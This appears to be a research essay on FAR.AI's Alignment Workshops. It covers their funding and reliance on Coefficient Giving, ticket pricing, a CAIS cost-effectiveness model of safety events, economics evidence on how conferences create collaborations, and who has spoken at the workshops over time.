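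Outsiders can't work out from these sums what a single workshop costs. At the New Orleans rate, a 300-person meeting like the one in San Diego would have cost about $335,000, and two of that size would have used only a fifth of the yearly money from the 2025 grant. Either the workshops have become much more expensive or most of the money goes to other things. FAR.AI's *Events* page for 2026 lists other events the money could pay for, including a two-day conference on controlling AI systems that try to evade their overseers, a meeting on AI-enabled terrorism during the UN General Assembly, and weekly seminars in Berkeley.

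Additional funding has not yet increased the number of Alignment Workshops per year. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced in January that the series would grow from two events a year to three. It held two in 2026, in London and Seoul, the same number as in 2024 and in 2025. But FAR.AI may not have meant calendar years, since the San Diego, London and Seoul workshops all fell within eight months.

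### Tickets

Guests now pay part of the cost. FAR.AI advertised tickets for San Diego at $250 to $1,300, depending on tier, and offered financial aid. In its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it invited readers to "submit your application for a ticket", so guests needed its approval as well as the money. It is unclear whether any earlier workshop charged for admission.

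The event page, *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, does not list prices, describe the tiers or give terms for the aid, and FAR.AI does not appear to have published who qualified for which price or whether speakers paid. Conferences commonly charge students least and company employees most, and FAR.AI probably did something similar. If so, OpenAI or Google would in effect have helped pay for a student's place.

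Ticket sales could have covered a small part of the meeting's cost or all of it. If all 300 guests had paid the lowest price, FAR.AI would have collected $75,000, less than a quarter of what the meeting would have cost at the New Orleans rate. If they had all paid the highest price, it would have collected $390,000 and made a small surplus. Some guests may have come for free, so the actual total could be anywhere from zero to $390,000.

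FAR.AI as a whole has not depended on ticket sales. According to Longterm Wiki, 95.7% of its $24.3 million revenue in 2024 came from contributions. The remaining $1 million or so came from all other sources, including any tickets, consulting fees and interest.

Hosts have good reasons to charge even when a donor could pay. People who have bought a ticket are more likely to attend, which matters when the host has rejected others to make room for them. Turnout was low at the free online unconference of 2024. A fee also lets companies with large travel budgets contribute, so donors do not subsidize their staff. But a $250 fee that is trivial for a professor with a grant is a large expense for a student paying out of pocket, unless aid is easy to get and arrives before the student has to commit.

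### How the unconferences paid their way

The 2022 unconference in New Orleans was free for participants and included breakfast, lunch and drinks. One donor, Nisan Stiennon, funded it. The organizers did not publish the amount, but a small, one-day event probably cost far less than FAR.AI's workshop in the same city a year later.

A single donor suits a one-off event, because the organizers can start as soon as that person agrees and don't have to sell tickets or write reports to several foundations. But relying on one donor is a poor basis for a series. Orpheus Lummis, who co-organized the meeting, was looking for money two years later on Manifund (2024), a website where donors can fund charitable projects. He described his existing support as "No funding for 2025."

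Lummis himself paid for most of his organization's work in 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, supported that year's online unconference and six months of seminars. Participants in the unconference also donated several hundred dollars in total.

With $3,000 in funding and more of his own money, Lummis planned to work a day and a half per week and run an online unconference, 12 seminars and a weekly newsletter. With more than $35,000, he could add events in Montreal, work with partner organizations and pay other team members. He aimed to have over 500 participants in the unconference. His larger budget for the year was about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy had recommended for FAR.AI's two-day event in New Orleans.

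Lummis listed lack of funding first among the reasons his project might fail, then his reliance on a small team that could burn out. The unconference he planned for 2025 does not appear in his organization's review of that year. A shortage of money is the obvious explanation, though other commitments could also explain it.

Funders have strongly affected which kinds of meeting survive, whether or not they meant to. FAR.AI, with millions of dollars and a full-time events staff, can book a venue a year ahead, while Lummis could not be sure of paying himself for two days a week. There is no public record of whether Open Philanthropy considered funding his unconference, so this does not show that large funders dislike the format. Somebody also paid for ILIAD2, a much more expensive alignment unconference. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) advertised five days in Berkeley for more than 100 researchers,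 with free tickets and help with travel and accommodation for those who needed it. ILIAD2 was in August and not beside a machine learning conference, so its organizers could not count on NeurIPS to bring people to town.

### How much FAR.AI depends on one funder

FAR.AI describes its backers as a "diverse group". It announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 and listed five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading AI companies.

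The contributions were very unequal. Coefficient Giving's two large grants that year add up to $35.3 million, which is already more than $30 million, so FAR.AI's announced total either left out the April grant or was very cautious. Coefficient Giving supplied most of the money unless the true total was about twice the announced one.

Tax filings point to the same source. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles them, lists four grants to FAR.AI under 2025, worth $15.4 million in total. Of this, $14,420,253 came through the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that distributes money for other donors, whom the listing does not name. That amount is exactly the sum of two Open Philanthropy grants, one of $12 million for supporting outside researchers, which FAR.AI reports on its *Grantmaking* page, and one of $2,420,253 for FAR.AI's communications and outreach, which Good Ventures lists. The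 match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Counting a smaller grant from Good Ventures itself, about 98% of the money in the compilation seems to have come from this source. The share of FAR.AI's whole income was probably lower, since these filings do not cover gifts from governments or individuals.

FAR.AI has mostly considered its independence from AI companies. Under the policy in *We are committed to transparency*, at most 10% of its annual revenue can come from for-profit AI developers or charities acting for them. It argues that philanthropy keeps it independent and lets it work on subjects that companies neglect. Within that scope, the policy is reasonable, because frontier labs send many speakers to the workshops, and a lab that also paid for the room would be in an awkward position when someone presented a flaw in its model.

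But the limit applies to total revenue, not to individual events. In 2024 it would have allowed about $2.4 million from AI developers, enough for seven meetings of San Diego's size at the New Orleans rate. There is no sign that a company has sponsored an Alignment Workshop, but the limit alone would not prevent it. The policy also doesn't limit how much a single philanthropist can give.

Neither FAR.AI nor Coefficient Giving appears to have publicly discussed whether the funding affects who speaks at or attends the workshops. The closest either has come was in January, when FAR.AI argued in an announcement that having several funders would help it "weather funding environment changes" and keep its research independent.

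### What dependence could do to topics and guests

A funder can shape a program without asking for anything. Open Philanthropy made both FAR.Futures grants from its budget for global catastrophic risks. FAR.AI's staff know this, and know that the 2025 grant lasts two years. If they had to choose between a session on AI takeover and one on biased hiring software, they might pick the first because it would look better in a renewal application. They might also sincerely think it more important, which is presumably why the funder chose them. An outsider could not tell from the program which reason led to the choice.

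FAR.Labs and Ai Salon announced a discussion of the broader version of this problem at FAR.AI's Berkeley coworking space. Their announcement, *FAR.Labs x Ai Salon*, starts from the view that AI safety money increasingly goes to technical alignment and catastrophic risk. The topic for discussion was how this affects other work.

FAR.AI's newsletter offers more direct evidence that donors' interests affect the organization's work, at least its research. In autumn 2025 FAR.AI sought up to $4 million a year for areas its existing donors did not cover, including testing models' safeguards, defenses against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, technical governance, and the risks of persuasive AI. It evidently wanted to expand this work more than its funding allowed.

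The effect on guests could be subtler. FAR.AI gives grants as well as receiving them, and according to Siviq it gave $1.46 million to outside researchers in 2024. It has considered only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, so an academic at an Alignment Workshop may be having lunch with someone who could nominate them. Staff of other funders also attend, and the San Diego workshop had a panel of them. FAR.AI's website quotes James Fox of Schmidt Sciences, which funds FAR.AI, as "a huge fan of all FAR AI events". Meeting funders is useful for researchers, who would otherwise know them only through application forms, but it also gives researchers a reason not to criticize a funder's favorite research program in front of its staff.

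### What would count as evidence

No public grant agreement specifies topics or guests, and no public correspondence shows a funder's employee editing a draft program. Either would be the clearest proof of influence. The published grant descriptions are only a few sentences long and set no conditions on topics or guests.

The programs provide some evidence that funders do not dictate the topics. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Divya Siddarth spoke about using AI agents to strengthen democracy, and two lightning talks dealt with privacy. A host that cared only about pleasing a funder of work on catastrophic risks could have chosen topics closer to that funder's interests. Topics that FAR.AI's donors had underfunded also got main talks. Xander Davies reported that the time needed to break some models' safeguards had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months, although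 testers still broke every one. Anna Gausen presented a study, with nearly 100,000 participants, of how AI influences people.

Davies and Gausen both work for the UK AI Security Institute, however, and FAR.AI's newsletter thanks the institute as a funder. Institute staff gave three of the 12 main talks in San Diego, more than staff from any other organization. The institute has one of the larger technical teams working on these questions, so any sensible committee would have considered its researchers, though the talks could also have been a favor to a funder. One could test the two explanations by comparing the institute's share of the talks before and after it began to fund FAR.AI, or with its share at safety workshops it doesn't fund.

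A similar count is possible for Coefficient Giving, which publishes its grants. If its grantees gave a far larger share of the talks than their share of good alignment research would predict, that would suggest that funding affects selection. Their share of good research is hard to estimate, because the funder supports so much of the field that its grantees would be common on any fair program. Only FAR.AI can do the count for guests, whose names it keeps private, but it could publish the totals.

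Rejected proposals would be even more informative. If speakers the program committee wanted had repeatedly been dropped after a funder saw the list, a single former committee member could disclose it. No such account seems to have appeared, which is mildly reassuring, but people who hope for another invitation or a grant have little reason to write one.

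## Evidence that such meetings change research

Nobody appears to have measured whether an Alignment Workshop changed what its guests work on. The closest attempt is a 2023 model by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that covers the official ML Safety Social at NeurIPS 2022. CAIS estimated that the social produced 29,000 "quality-adjusted research years" per $1 million, against 3,300 for the official ML Safety Workshop at the same conference. Both figures depend on how far the events shifted people's research topics, which CAIS estimated from the impressions of people familiar with the programs.

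### A model of one evening

A quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as ten scientist's years, and an engineer's or PhD student's year counts as a tenth of one. CAIS considers research on trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model and activated by a trigger) ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so a scientist's year on trojans counts as ten QARYs.

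For each participant, CAIS multiplies the weights together and adds up the result over 60 years:

Q = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

Here, s is the weight for the person's role and a is their ability compared with the average machine learning researcher. The terms inside the integral can change from year to year: h is the time spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is a discount for research done later, and k is the probability that the person still works in AI. An event's benefit is the participants' total Q with the event minus their total without it. CAIS divides this benefit by the cost in millions of dollars to get cost-effectiveness.

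CAIS's simplest example is an imaginary $100,000 program for 100 researchers who would otherwise spend their careers on topics irrelevant to safety. The program raises the relevance of their work to 0.01, and every other term equals 1. Each researcher then produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so the program produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

For the real events, CAIS replaced these simple assumptions with estimates, a few at a time.

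| Estimates included so far | Social, QARYs | Social, per $1 million | Workshop, QARYs | Workshop, per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and attendance | 180 | 34,000 | 340 | 3,100 |
| Participants' roles | 400 | 77,000 | 710 | 6,500 |
| Relevance of their research | 2,100 | 394,000 | 5,200 | 47,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and the discount for later research | 150 | 29,000 | 360 | 3,300 |

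The figure of 180 QARYs for the social is still based on 0.6 per person, which implies about 300 guests. Because many guests were professors, CAIS counted the average guest as about 2.2 scientists, which raised the total to 400. CAIS then assumed that the social had raised the average relevance of guests' later research by about 0.05, five times the increase in the simple example, and the total rose to 2,100. The last step cut the total to 150, mainly because CAIS values research 20% less for each year of delay. At that rate, 60 years of work are worth about four and a half years of work done now.

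The result is 300 guests × 2.2 scientists × 0.05 × 4.5 years, or about 150 QARYs. The budget was $5,200, which gives about 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

The social produced less than half as many QARYs as the workshop but was more cost-effective, because it cost about $15 per attendee compared with about $200 per participant. Most of the workshop's cost was its $100,000 in prizes. CAIS estimated that cutting the prizes by $75,000 would have kept more than two-thirds of the workshop's benefit and doubled its cost-effectiveness.

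A private host is unlikely to achieve the same rate because it has to find its own venue. Spending $1 million on parties would not produce 29,000 QARYs either, since each conference has a limited number of people to invite and CAIS warns that socials scale poorly. CAIS also defined attendees generously, trying to count everyone who stayed for more than five minutes, so a professor who stayed for six minutes counted as much as ten scientists who stayed all evening.

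### The assumption behind the result

Average relevance would rise by 0.05 if one guest in 200 switched from an irrelevant topic to one as relevant as trojans and everyone else carried on as before. In a crowd of 300, that means one or two people, which is not absurd for an evening at which students and professors met safety researchers.

The estimated effect looks less modest relative to the starting point. A reader who went through CAIS's code calculated that the social was estimated to have raised average relevance from about 0.21 to 0.26, a 25% increase, and to have produced about half a QARY per guest. The reader found this surprising for a social and wondered whether CAIS knew of an especially valuable collaboration that had started there.

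Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had a more basic objection. The results seemed to rely heavily on the number of "conversions", or people who changed topic, and Filan could not find an explanation of where those numbers came from. The modelers replied that they had asked practitioners with direct experience of the programs which topics participants worked on before and afterwards, then applied CAIS's judgments of how relevant each topic was. They agreed this was far from perfect and said they would prefer to survey participants before and after an event. Filan still had little sense of why the practitioners believed what they did.

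The modelers also argued that the comparison between programs did not depend much on conversions, because they had assumed effects on relevance that differed by a factor of only about two, while costs per participant differed by a factor of about 20. But Filan pointed out that the factor of two is itself an assumption. Workshop participants may spend a day listening to talks and discussing papers, which could plausibly change far more minds than a party.

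The benefit is proportional to the assumed shift. If the shift were a tenth as large, the social would produce about 2,900 QARYs per $1 million, slightly less than the workshop, assuming the workshop's figure stayed the same. That is still 17 times the 170 per $1 million that CAIS calculated for paying an exceptionally able scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year. The social cost so little that it would match the scientist's figure with only about a 1% chance of having converted a single guest.

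CAIS's model takes the shift in guests' research as an input, so it can't test whether that shift happened. CAIS would have calculated the same 150 QARYs if all 300 guests had gone home and continued with the research they had planned. Varying the assumed shift shows how much the estimate depends on it, but finding out whether guests changed their research would require observing them.

Those observations should be possible by now. With a 20% discount, nearly 60% of the benefit should have arrived by the end of 2026, four years after the social, and much of it should be visible in the guests' papers. CAIS recommended comparing participants' research records before and after its programs with those of similar people who did not take part, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison for the social.

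### What happens after scientists meet

Economists have studied meetings in other sciences much more carefully, though they have mostly measured who works with whom and not who changes topic.

The best evidence that a short meeting can cause a collaboration comes from a randomized trial at Harvard Medical School. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with administrators offering up to 15 grants for medical imaging research. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia, where the researchers randomly divided them among four rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the rest walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet of all the posters and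 contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information about each other and had missed only the conversation.

Pairs who came on the same night were 75% more likely to later apply for a grant together if they sat in the same room (0.28%, compared with 0.16% for pairs in different rooms). Only 19 same-room pairs applied together, about eight more than expected at the different-room rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from 4% to 112%. An initial analysis found no difference in how reviewers scored the applications.

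Participants in this trial had an urgent reason to find a partner, because every application needed at least two people and was due within weeks. An Alignment Workshop would probably have a smaller effect for that reason. However, FAR.AI's guests can choose whom to meet from the attendee list, which should work better than being assigned to a room at random and may make the effect larger.

In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed 306 of the same researchers for six years. Overall, pairs who had shared a room did not publish more papers together than other pairs. Sharing a room seemed to help pairs whose fields partly overlapped. They wrote about 1.2 more joint papers, while pairs in the same field wrote about one fewer. But the partly overlapping pairs were only 1.9% of the total, and the confidence interval for their gain included zero.

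*Engineering serendipity* also provides rare evidence about research topics. Same-room pairs were more likely than other pairs to publish in journals on advanced imaging, the subject of the symposium (21% versus 6%). This suggests that 90 minutes of conversation can affect what people study as well as whom they study it with. However, this was a side comparison, and all the participants were already interested enough in imaging to apply for money to work on it. The result may not apply to machine learning professors who have never thought about alignment.

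In 2012 a hurricane led the American Political Science Association to cancel a much larger meeting, its annual conference in New Orleans, with less than 48 hours' notice. The program was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, could identify thousands of people who were expected to meet but did not. They tracked how often people on the association's programs from 2009 to 2012 later wrote papers together, and compared the trend with that of a similar conference in the Midwest that took place every year.

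The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, the economists expected 624 joint papers and found 548. The clearest losses were among people at different institutions, who had fewer other chances to meet. But Campos and colleagues could not detect a change in how many papers people published, and their estimates weakly suggest that participants wrote with somebody else instead.

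These political scientists lost an entire conference, with close to 3,000 papers, to the hurricane. Someone who is going to NeurIPS anyway would lose much less if FAR.AI canceled its workshop, because they would still have a week in which to run into many of the same people. Guests who come to town only for the workshop would face a loss closer to that of the political scientists.

The Gordon Research Conferences (GRC), a long-running series in the natural sciences, are the closest match in size and format. *About GRC* describes meetings that focus on unpublished research and leave afternoons free for informal networking. Organizers review applications, and the 80 to 150 people who usually attend each meeting spend a week together at a remote site.

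Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, used attendance lists from 15 such conferences in biology in the 1990s to match 1,254 attendees with similar scientists who had not gone. They estimated that going increased later collaborations with other attendees by 9.4% for scientists who had never published with anyone else at the conference and by 19.5% for those who had. Attendees' total number of collaborations did not rise significantly. Junior researchers, whose first paper was at most ten years old, were 64% more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with fellow attendees.

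People may go to a conference because they are already looking for collaborators. Chai and Freeman tried to correct for this by predicting attendance from how far away scientists lived, how long they had been publishing and how typical their research was of the conference. The method works only if these factors affect collaboration solely through attendance. That is doubtful, because their own results show that attendees who were junior or lived nearby formed more collaborations. The correction reduced their estimated increase for people with no earlier ties from more than tenfold to 9.4%.

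Repeated contact may matter more than any single meeting. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* uses differences in when scientists served on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Pairs who served together cited each other more for up to ten years, and the effect grew with the number of times they had interacted. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (2024) covers a program that the Canadian research organization CIFAR has run for decades. Its members collaborated more than the growth of collaboration in their field would explain, but CIFAR chose them, and they may already have been unusually keen to collaborate. Both results favor a series with returning guests over a one-off party, but FAR.AI has not published how many of its guests return.

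It is reasonable to expect an Alignment Workshop to create some collaborations that would not otherwise have existed, particularly for junior researchers and people from different institutions. There is much less reason to expect it to increase the total amount of research. That may not matter for field-building, since the organizers would achieve their aim if a professor wrote the same number of papers but devoted one to alignment. But counting co-authors would not show whether a workshop had this effect, because the count would also include researchers who met there and wrote a paper together but would have worked on alignment anyway.

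### Participants' accounts and surveys

Some participants have described changes that co-authorship counts miss. Aaron Tucker, who attended the 2022 unconference in New Orleans, credited the 2018 unconference with "a large role" in the choice to study AI safety at graduate school. The organizers quote Tucker on Manifund.

Tucker's statement is better evidence than most praise for events because it names a specific decision with consequences lasting for years. If the 2018 meeting had about 100 guests, the limit in 2022, and Tucker would otherwise have worked on something irrelevant to safety, this decision alone would mean a rate of about one in 100, higher than the one in 200 that CAIS's model implies for its social. But people who go to a safety unconference are usually interested in safety already, and "a large role" doesn't rule out that Tucker would have gone to graduate school for it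 anyway. The organizers also chose the quotation for an appeal to donors, which would not have quoted guests who found the day useless.

The other testimonials are vaguer. Haydn Belfield described the 2022 meeting as helpful for "launching collaborations" but did not name one. Most respondents to a small survey rated the organizers' 2024 online unconference positively. The organizers estimated that participants had formed 30 to 100 new professional connections there, but did not report how many led to research.

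A talk can also change someone's plans without producing a new co-author. Chai and Freeman interviewed 18 life scientists about conferences, and a British molecular biologist recalled having a theory that the group had no confidence in. Then a visitor from Harvard talked about something "utterly different", which made the theory seem worth a few experiments. Something similar could easily happen at an Alignment Workshop, but FAR.AI puts nearly all its prepared talks online, so some of this influence would reach people who were not invited.

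Coefficient Giving, FAR.AI's main funder, has studied career influences more systematically. Asya Bergal, who works on its team for bringing people into the field, describes surveys in 2020 and 2023 of people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks. In 2023, respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without prompting. Of the 329, 25% named a university group, 20% named the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, and 12% named the effective altruism movement's conferences. Altogether, 60% listed something the team was funding.

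The published list of common answers includes neither the Alignment Workshop nor the AI Safety Unconference. This is weak evidence against their influence, because the survey was poorly suited to detecting it. The first Alignment Workshop took place only in February 2023. The list also leaves out influences named by fewer than five people, so a meeting of 80 to 150 guests could change several careers without appearing on it. The respondents probably included few senior machine learning professors, the group the workshop's founders most wanted to reach. The survey also could not show how many people attended the same events and then did something else.

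In some career stories in the same article, small residential workshops play a large part. Max went to a retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022 and met someone who offered him a teaching position at a machine learning bootcamp. He stayed in the area for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected, and the position led to an internship and later a job. The story of how Marius Hobbhahn, who spoke at the San Diego workshop, came to found Apollo Research mentions a book, a research grant and a training program, but no event held beside a conference. Asya Bergal chose these people because they seemed to be doing important work, so their stories show how events can change careers but not how often they do.

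FAR.AI does not appear to have published a follow-up survey of its guests. It could learn a lot by asking them a year later whether they had started a project with someone they met, or dropped one because of a conversation. Kyungeun Lim, for example, left the London workshop with a possible collaboration, and a short email would show whether it happened.

### A test FAR.AI could run

FAR.AI invites people who are likely to do good safety research whether or not they attend, and a survey of guests would not correct for this. Comparing guests with all the rejected applicants would make the workshop seem to work even if it had no effect.

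A fairer comparison would use only applicants near the cutoff for an invitation. If staff scored every application and invited everyone above 70, applicants with scores of 71 and 69 would be nearly identical apart from the invitation. Any sizable difference in their research two years later would probably be due to the workshop. Chai and Freeman originally planned a similar comparison between scientists who attended a Gordon conference and those who were accepted but did not go. They had to abandon it because the event's manager was concerned about privacy. FAR.AI has its own records and could do the analysis itself, or give an outside researcher access and publish only the totals.

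FAR.AI may not have a single score to use, since it appears to choose guests partly for the mix of fields. A lottery would not require one. Staff could invite the people they were sure they wanted, turn down those who were clearly unsuitable, and draw names for the last places from the rest, separately for each field if they wanted to keep the balance. They would be turning away some of the people in the draw anyway. They should tell applicants about the lottery in advance.

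Application forms supply part of the baseline. Two years later, a researcher who did not know who had been invited could classify all applicants' new papers by topic and note any co-authors from the workshop. Public papers are better than a questionnaire, which rejected applicants would have little reason to answer.

The main practical obstacle to such an experiment is the number of people it would need. Suppose that 20% of the borderline applicants who were turned away began a new safety project within two years. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 40% among those invited, FAR.AI would need about 80 people in each group, which it might reach over a few workshops. Detecting an increase to 30% would require about 290 in each. Detecting a change of one person in 200, the rate implied by CAIS's model of the social, would require about 100,000 in each, far more than attend any of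 the three conferences. An experiment could therefore show whether a two-day workshop has a large effect, but it could fail to detect the effect of a cheap social that was well worth its cost.

Some rejected applicants would meet the guests anyway at the conference or the open social, and others would get into a later workshop. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants, so it would be of little use for estimating the effect on the famous professors whom FAR.AI invites directly. Persuading one of them might matter more than persuading twenty students.

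FAR.AI could copy the Harvard trial to learn something about those guests without rejecting anybody. It could randomly assign people to some of the discussion groups or lunch tables, and later check whether those who sat together were more likely to write papers together or take up each other's topics. With 300 guests there are nearly 45,000 possible pairs, more than in the Harvard trial. The experiment would measure the value of meeting a particular person at the workshop, not the value of attending, but it would cost almost nothing and could begin at the San Francisco meeting in April 2027.

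## Whether the events widened the community or kept it closed

Most speakers at an Alignment Workshop have not spoken at an earlier one, and since the series moved to Asia they have included researchers from Chinese and Korean institutions. The series has done much less to bring in people who study bias and fairness. Whether the workshops widened the community depends on whether they drew more people and different people, whether newcomers stayed, and whether people without an invitation could take part. FAR.AI keeps its guest lists private, so most of the evidence about who came and who returned concerns speakers.

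### More people, in a field that grew faster

Attendance doubled between the 2023 and 2025 workshops beside NeurIPS, but interest in AI safety seems to have grown much faster. MATS, which pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. If growth was steady, applications would have increased more than sevenfold in two years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

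MATS applications and FAR.AI workshop attendance measure different things, because anyone can apply to MATS while FAR.AI decides how many people to seat. A workshop with room for 300 will have 300 guests whether 500 or 5,000 people want to come. The number of expressions of interest would be a better measure of demand, but FAR.AI has not published it. If interest in its workshops rose nearly as fast as interest in MATS, they became harder to get into even as they grew.

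The growth of the field is therefore enough to explain the larger crowds. The workshops may have contributed a little to that growth, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT three months before the first workshop is a much more likely cause.

The number of speakers hasn't grown with the audience. FAR.AI named 37 speakers in New Orleans and 37 in San Diego, so about one in four participants spoke in New Orleans and at most one in eight in San Diego.

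### Who has spoken

The table covers the San Francisco meeting and the five workshops held beside conferences. It counts each person named as a speaker, panelist, interviewer or moderator once per edition. The names come from the published talk lists and, because those are incomplete, from FAR.AI's written accounts. For example, *Vienna Alignment Workshop* credits the opening panel to "Multiple Speakers", but Tan names them.

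| Edition | Speakers | Had spoken at any earlier edition in the table | Had spoken at the previous edition in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, February 2023 | 25 | – | – |
| New Orleans, December 2023 | 37 | 8 (22%) | 8 (22%) |
| Vienna, July 2024 | 24 | 6 (25%) | 5 (21%) |
| Singapore, April 2025 | 30 | 5 (17%) | 2 (7%) |
| San Diego, December 2025 | 37 | 11 (30%) | 5 (14%) |
| Seoul, July 2026 | 28 | 10 (36%) | 4 (14%) |

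The count leaves out the workshops in Santa Cruz and London, so some people who appear new may have spoken there. It also leaves out the funders on the San Diego panel, whom FAR.AI did not name.

The share of speakers who had spoken at any earlier edition rose to 36% in Seoul. It would probably have risen even if the organizers had no preference for people they knew, because the pool of former speakers grew from 25 before New Orleans to 123 before Seoul. The share who had spoken at the immediately preceding edition, which is largely unaffected by this growth, fell from 22% to 14%.

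The 181 places were filled by 141 people, 112 of whom appeared only once. Stephen Casper, who studies how to make models resist tampering, spoke at all five workshops beside conferences. Adam Gleave spoke at four, and six others spoke at three each. A small core kept returning, while turnover among the rest was high. No comparable count exists for other invitation-only meetings, so it is unclear whether this turnover is unusually high.

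However, a new speaker isn't necessarily new to AI safety. Kellin Pelrine, for example, first appears in the table in Seoul but works for FAR.AI. The speakers' affiliations better indicate how far the organizers looked beyond their own field. FAR.AI published affiliations for everyone it named in San Diego and nearly everyone in Seoul, but for far fewer speakers at earlier editions. The next table uses the first affiliation FAR.AI lists for each person.

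| Affiliation | San Diego 2025 | Seoul 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University or academic institute | 16 (43%) | 9 (32%) |
| Company | 10 (27%) | 4 (14%) |
| Nonprofit | 7 (19%) | 11 (39%) |
| Government | 4 (11%) | 3 (11%) |
| Not given | 0 | 1 (4%) |

Nonprofit speakers made up twice as large a share of the speakers in Seoul as in San Diego. Three of the 11 in Seoul were from FAR.AI, and most of the others were from organizations that specialize in AI risk, such as LawZero, GovAI and Truthful AI. The first workshop aimed to reach mainstream machine learning researchers, so by that standard Seoul's program was more inward-looking. But two editions are too few to show a trend, and the number of company speakers in San Diego was partly due to the closing session with frontier labs.

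### The move to Asia

About 75% of the San Diego speakers were from North American organizations, compared with about 60% in Seoul. Only two in San Diego had affiliations outside North America and Europe: Yisen Wang of Peking University and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. Seoul had four, from Alibaba, Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Korea's AI safety institute. Neither speaker list includes anyone with an affiliation in Africa or Latin America.

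Holding the workshop in Singapore did not immediately change who had the most prominent places on its program. People at North American and British institutions gave the keynote and all ten of the other main talks that *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* describes. Researchers at Asian institutions spoke in the five-minute lightning sessions, where Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua presented a way to use a model's reasoning to make it safer and Tianwei Zhang described the Singapore AI Safety Institute's work on testing generative models.

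Dong spoke again in Seoul, and FAR.AI's account of that event mentions no separate lightning session. He proposed judging an AI agent's work step by step, for example by checking each stage of a medical diagnosis against clinical guidelines. Changyi Li of Fudan presented a system that automatically generates test situations, and found that models that look safe under normal conditions can fail under pressure. Jiayu Shen described Alibaba's public specification of how its models should behave. The company revises its 43 guidelines using expert reviews and public questionnaires that show where people interpret the rules differently.

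These talks covered work that a meeting in California might have missed, including rules written by a major Chinese developer. Korean research was less visible. Myuhng-Joo Kim, from the government's institute, was the only speaker with a Korean affiliation, although Kimin Lee of KAIST was on the program committee.

The conferences partly explain the wider geography, since the workshops held without one have all been in London or northern California. Transformer describes a field concentrated in those two places, where colleagues are often friends or partners. Holding workshops beside ICML and ICLR took the series to places where fewer guests could be people who already shared an office.

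### Academics from outside the field

The strongest evidence that the events widened the community comes from 2023. Academics already well known in other parts of machine learning gave lightning talks in San Francisco, and the program in *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* also included such academics. In New Orleans, for example, Elad Hazan spoke about using regret minimization to make AI systems safer through debate. Regret minimization is a method for making repeated decisions nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Boaz Barak spoke about the limits of watermarking, which tries to mark AI output so that people can recognize it.

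Some guests also disagreed with common assumptions in alignment. In San Francisco, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, which fits badly with the fear of a superintelligence pursuing one goal with perfect consistency. Barak urged researchers to focus on the medium term. Both spoke again in New Orleans, so their disagreement evidently did not stop them from being invited back.

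Yoshua Bengio is harder to classify. He gave the keynotes at the New Orleans, Singapore and San Diego workshops, three of the five held beside conferences. In New Orleans he discussed Bayesian methods for estimating whether a system is safe and called for a network of democratically governed AI labs. In Singapore and San Diego he promoted his plan for AI without goals of its own, which Iulian Serban of LawZero also presented in Seoul.

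*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* reports that Bengio had been skeptical about the risks of AI until ChatGPT's release changed his mind. He is the kind of eminent machine learning researcher the founders hoped to win over, but the workshops did not cause his change of mind. His first keynote was a sign that alignment had gained an important supporter. By his third, he was one of the best-known people in the field, and inviting him again did little to widen it. A series that recruits outsiders and keeps inviting them will look more closed over time.

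### Whether the newcomers stayed

Speaking again is nearly the only public test of whether someone stayed in the field, but it is a poor one, since people can keep working on alignment without giving more talks. Of the 25 San Francisco speakers, nine spoke at one or more of the five later workshops in the table. Ten of the 29 people who first spoke in New Orleans also returned to speak at a later one, as did two of the 18 who first spoke in Vienna and six of the 25 who first spoke in Singapore. The later groups have had fewer chances to return.

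Of the original speakers, only Samuel Bowman spoke in San Diego, and none spoke in Seoul. Roger Grosse, who had spoken in San Francisco and New Orleans, was on San Diego's program committee.

A few people's talks show their work changing. In February 2023 Aleksander Madry presented "datamodels", which predict how training data affect a model's behavior, as a new approach to alignment. His December talk was titled "Preparedness @ OpenAI". His work had clearly moved closer to the risks of frontier models, but the program doesn't show that a conversation in San Francisco led to the change, and an expert of his standing would have had other reasons to work on those risks.

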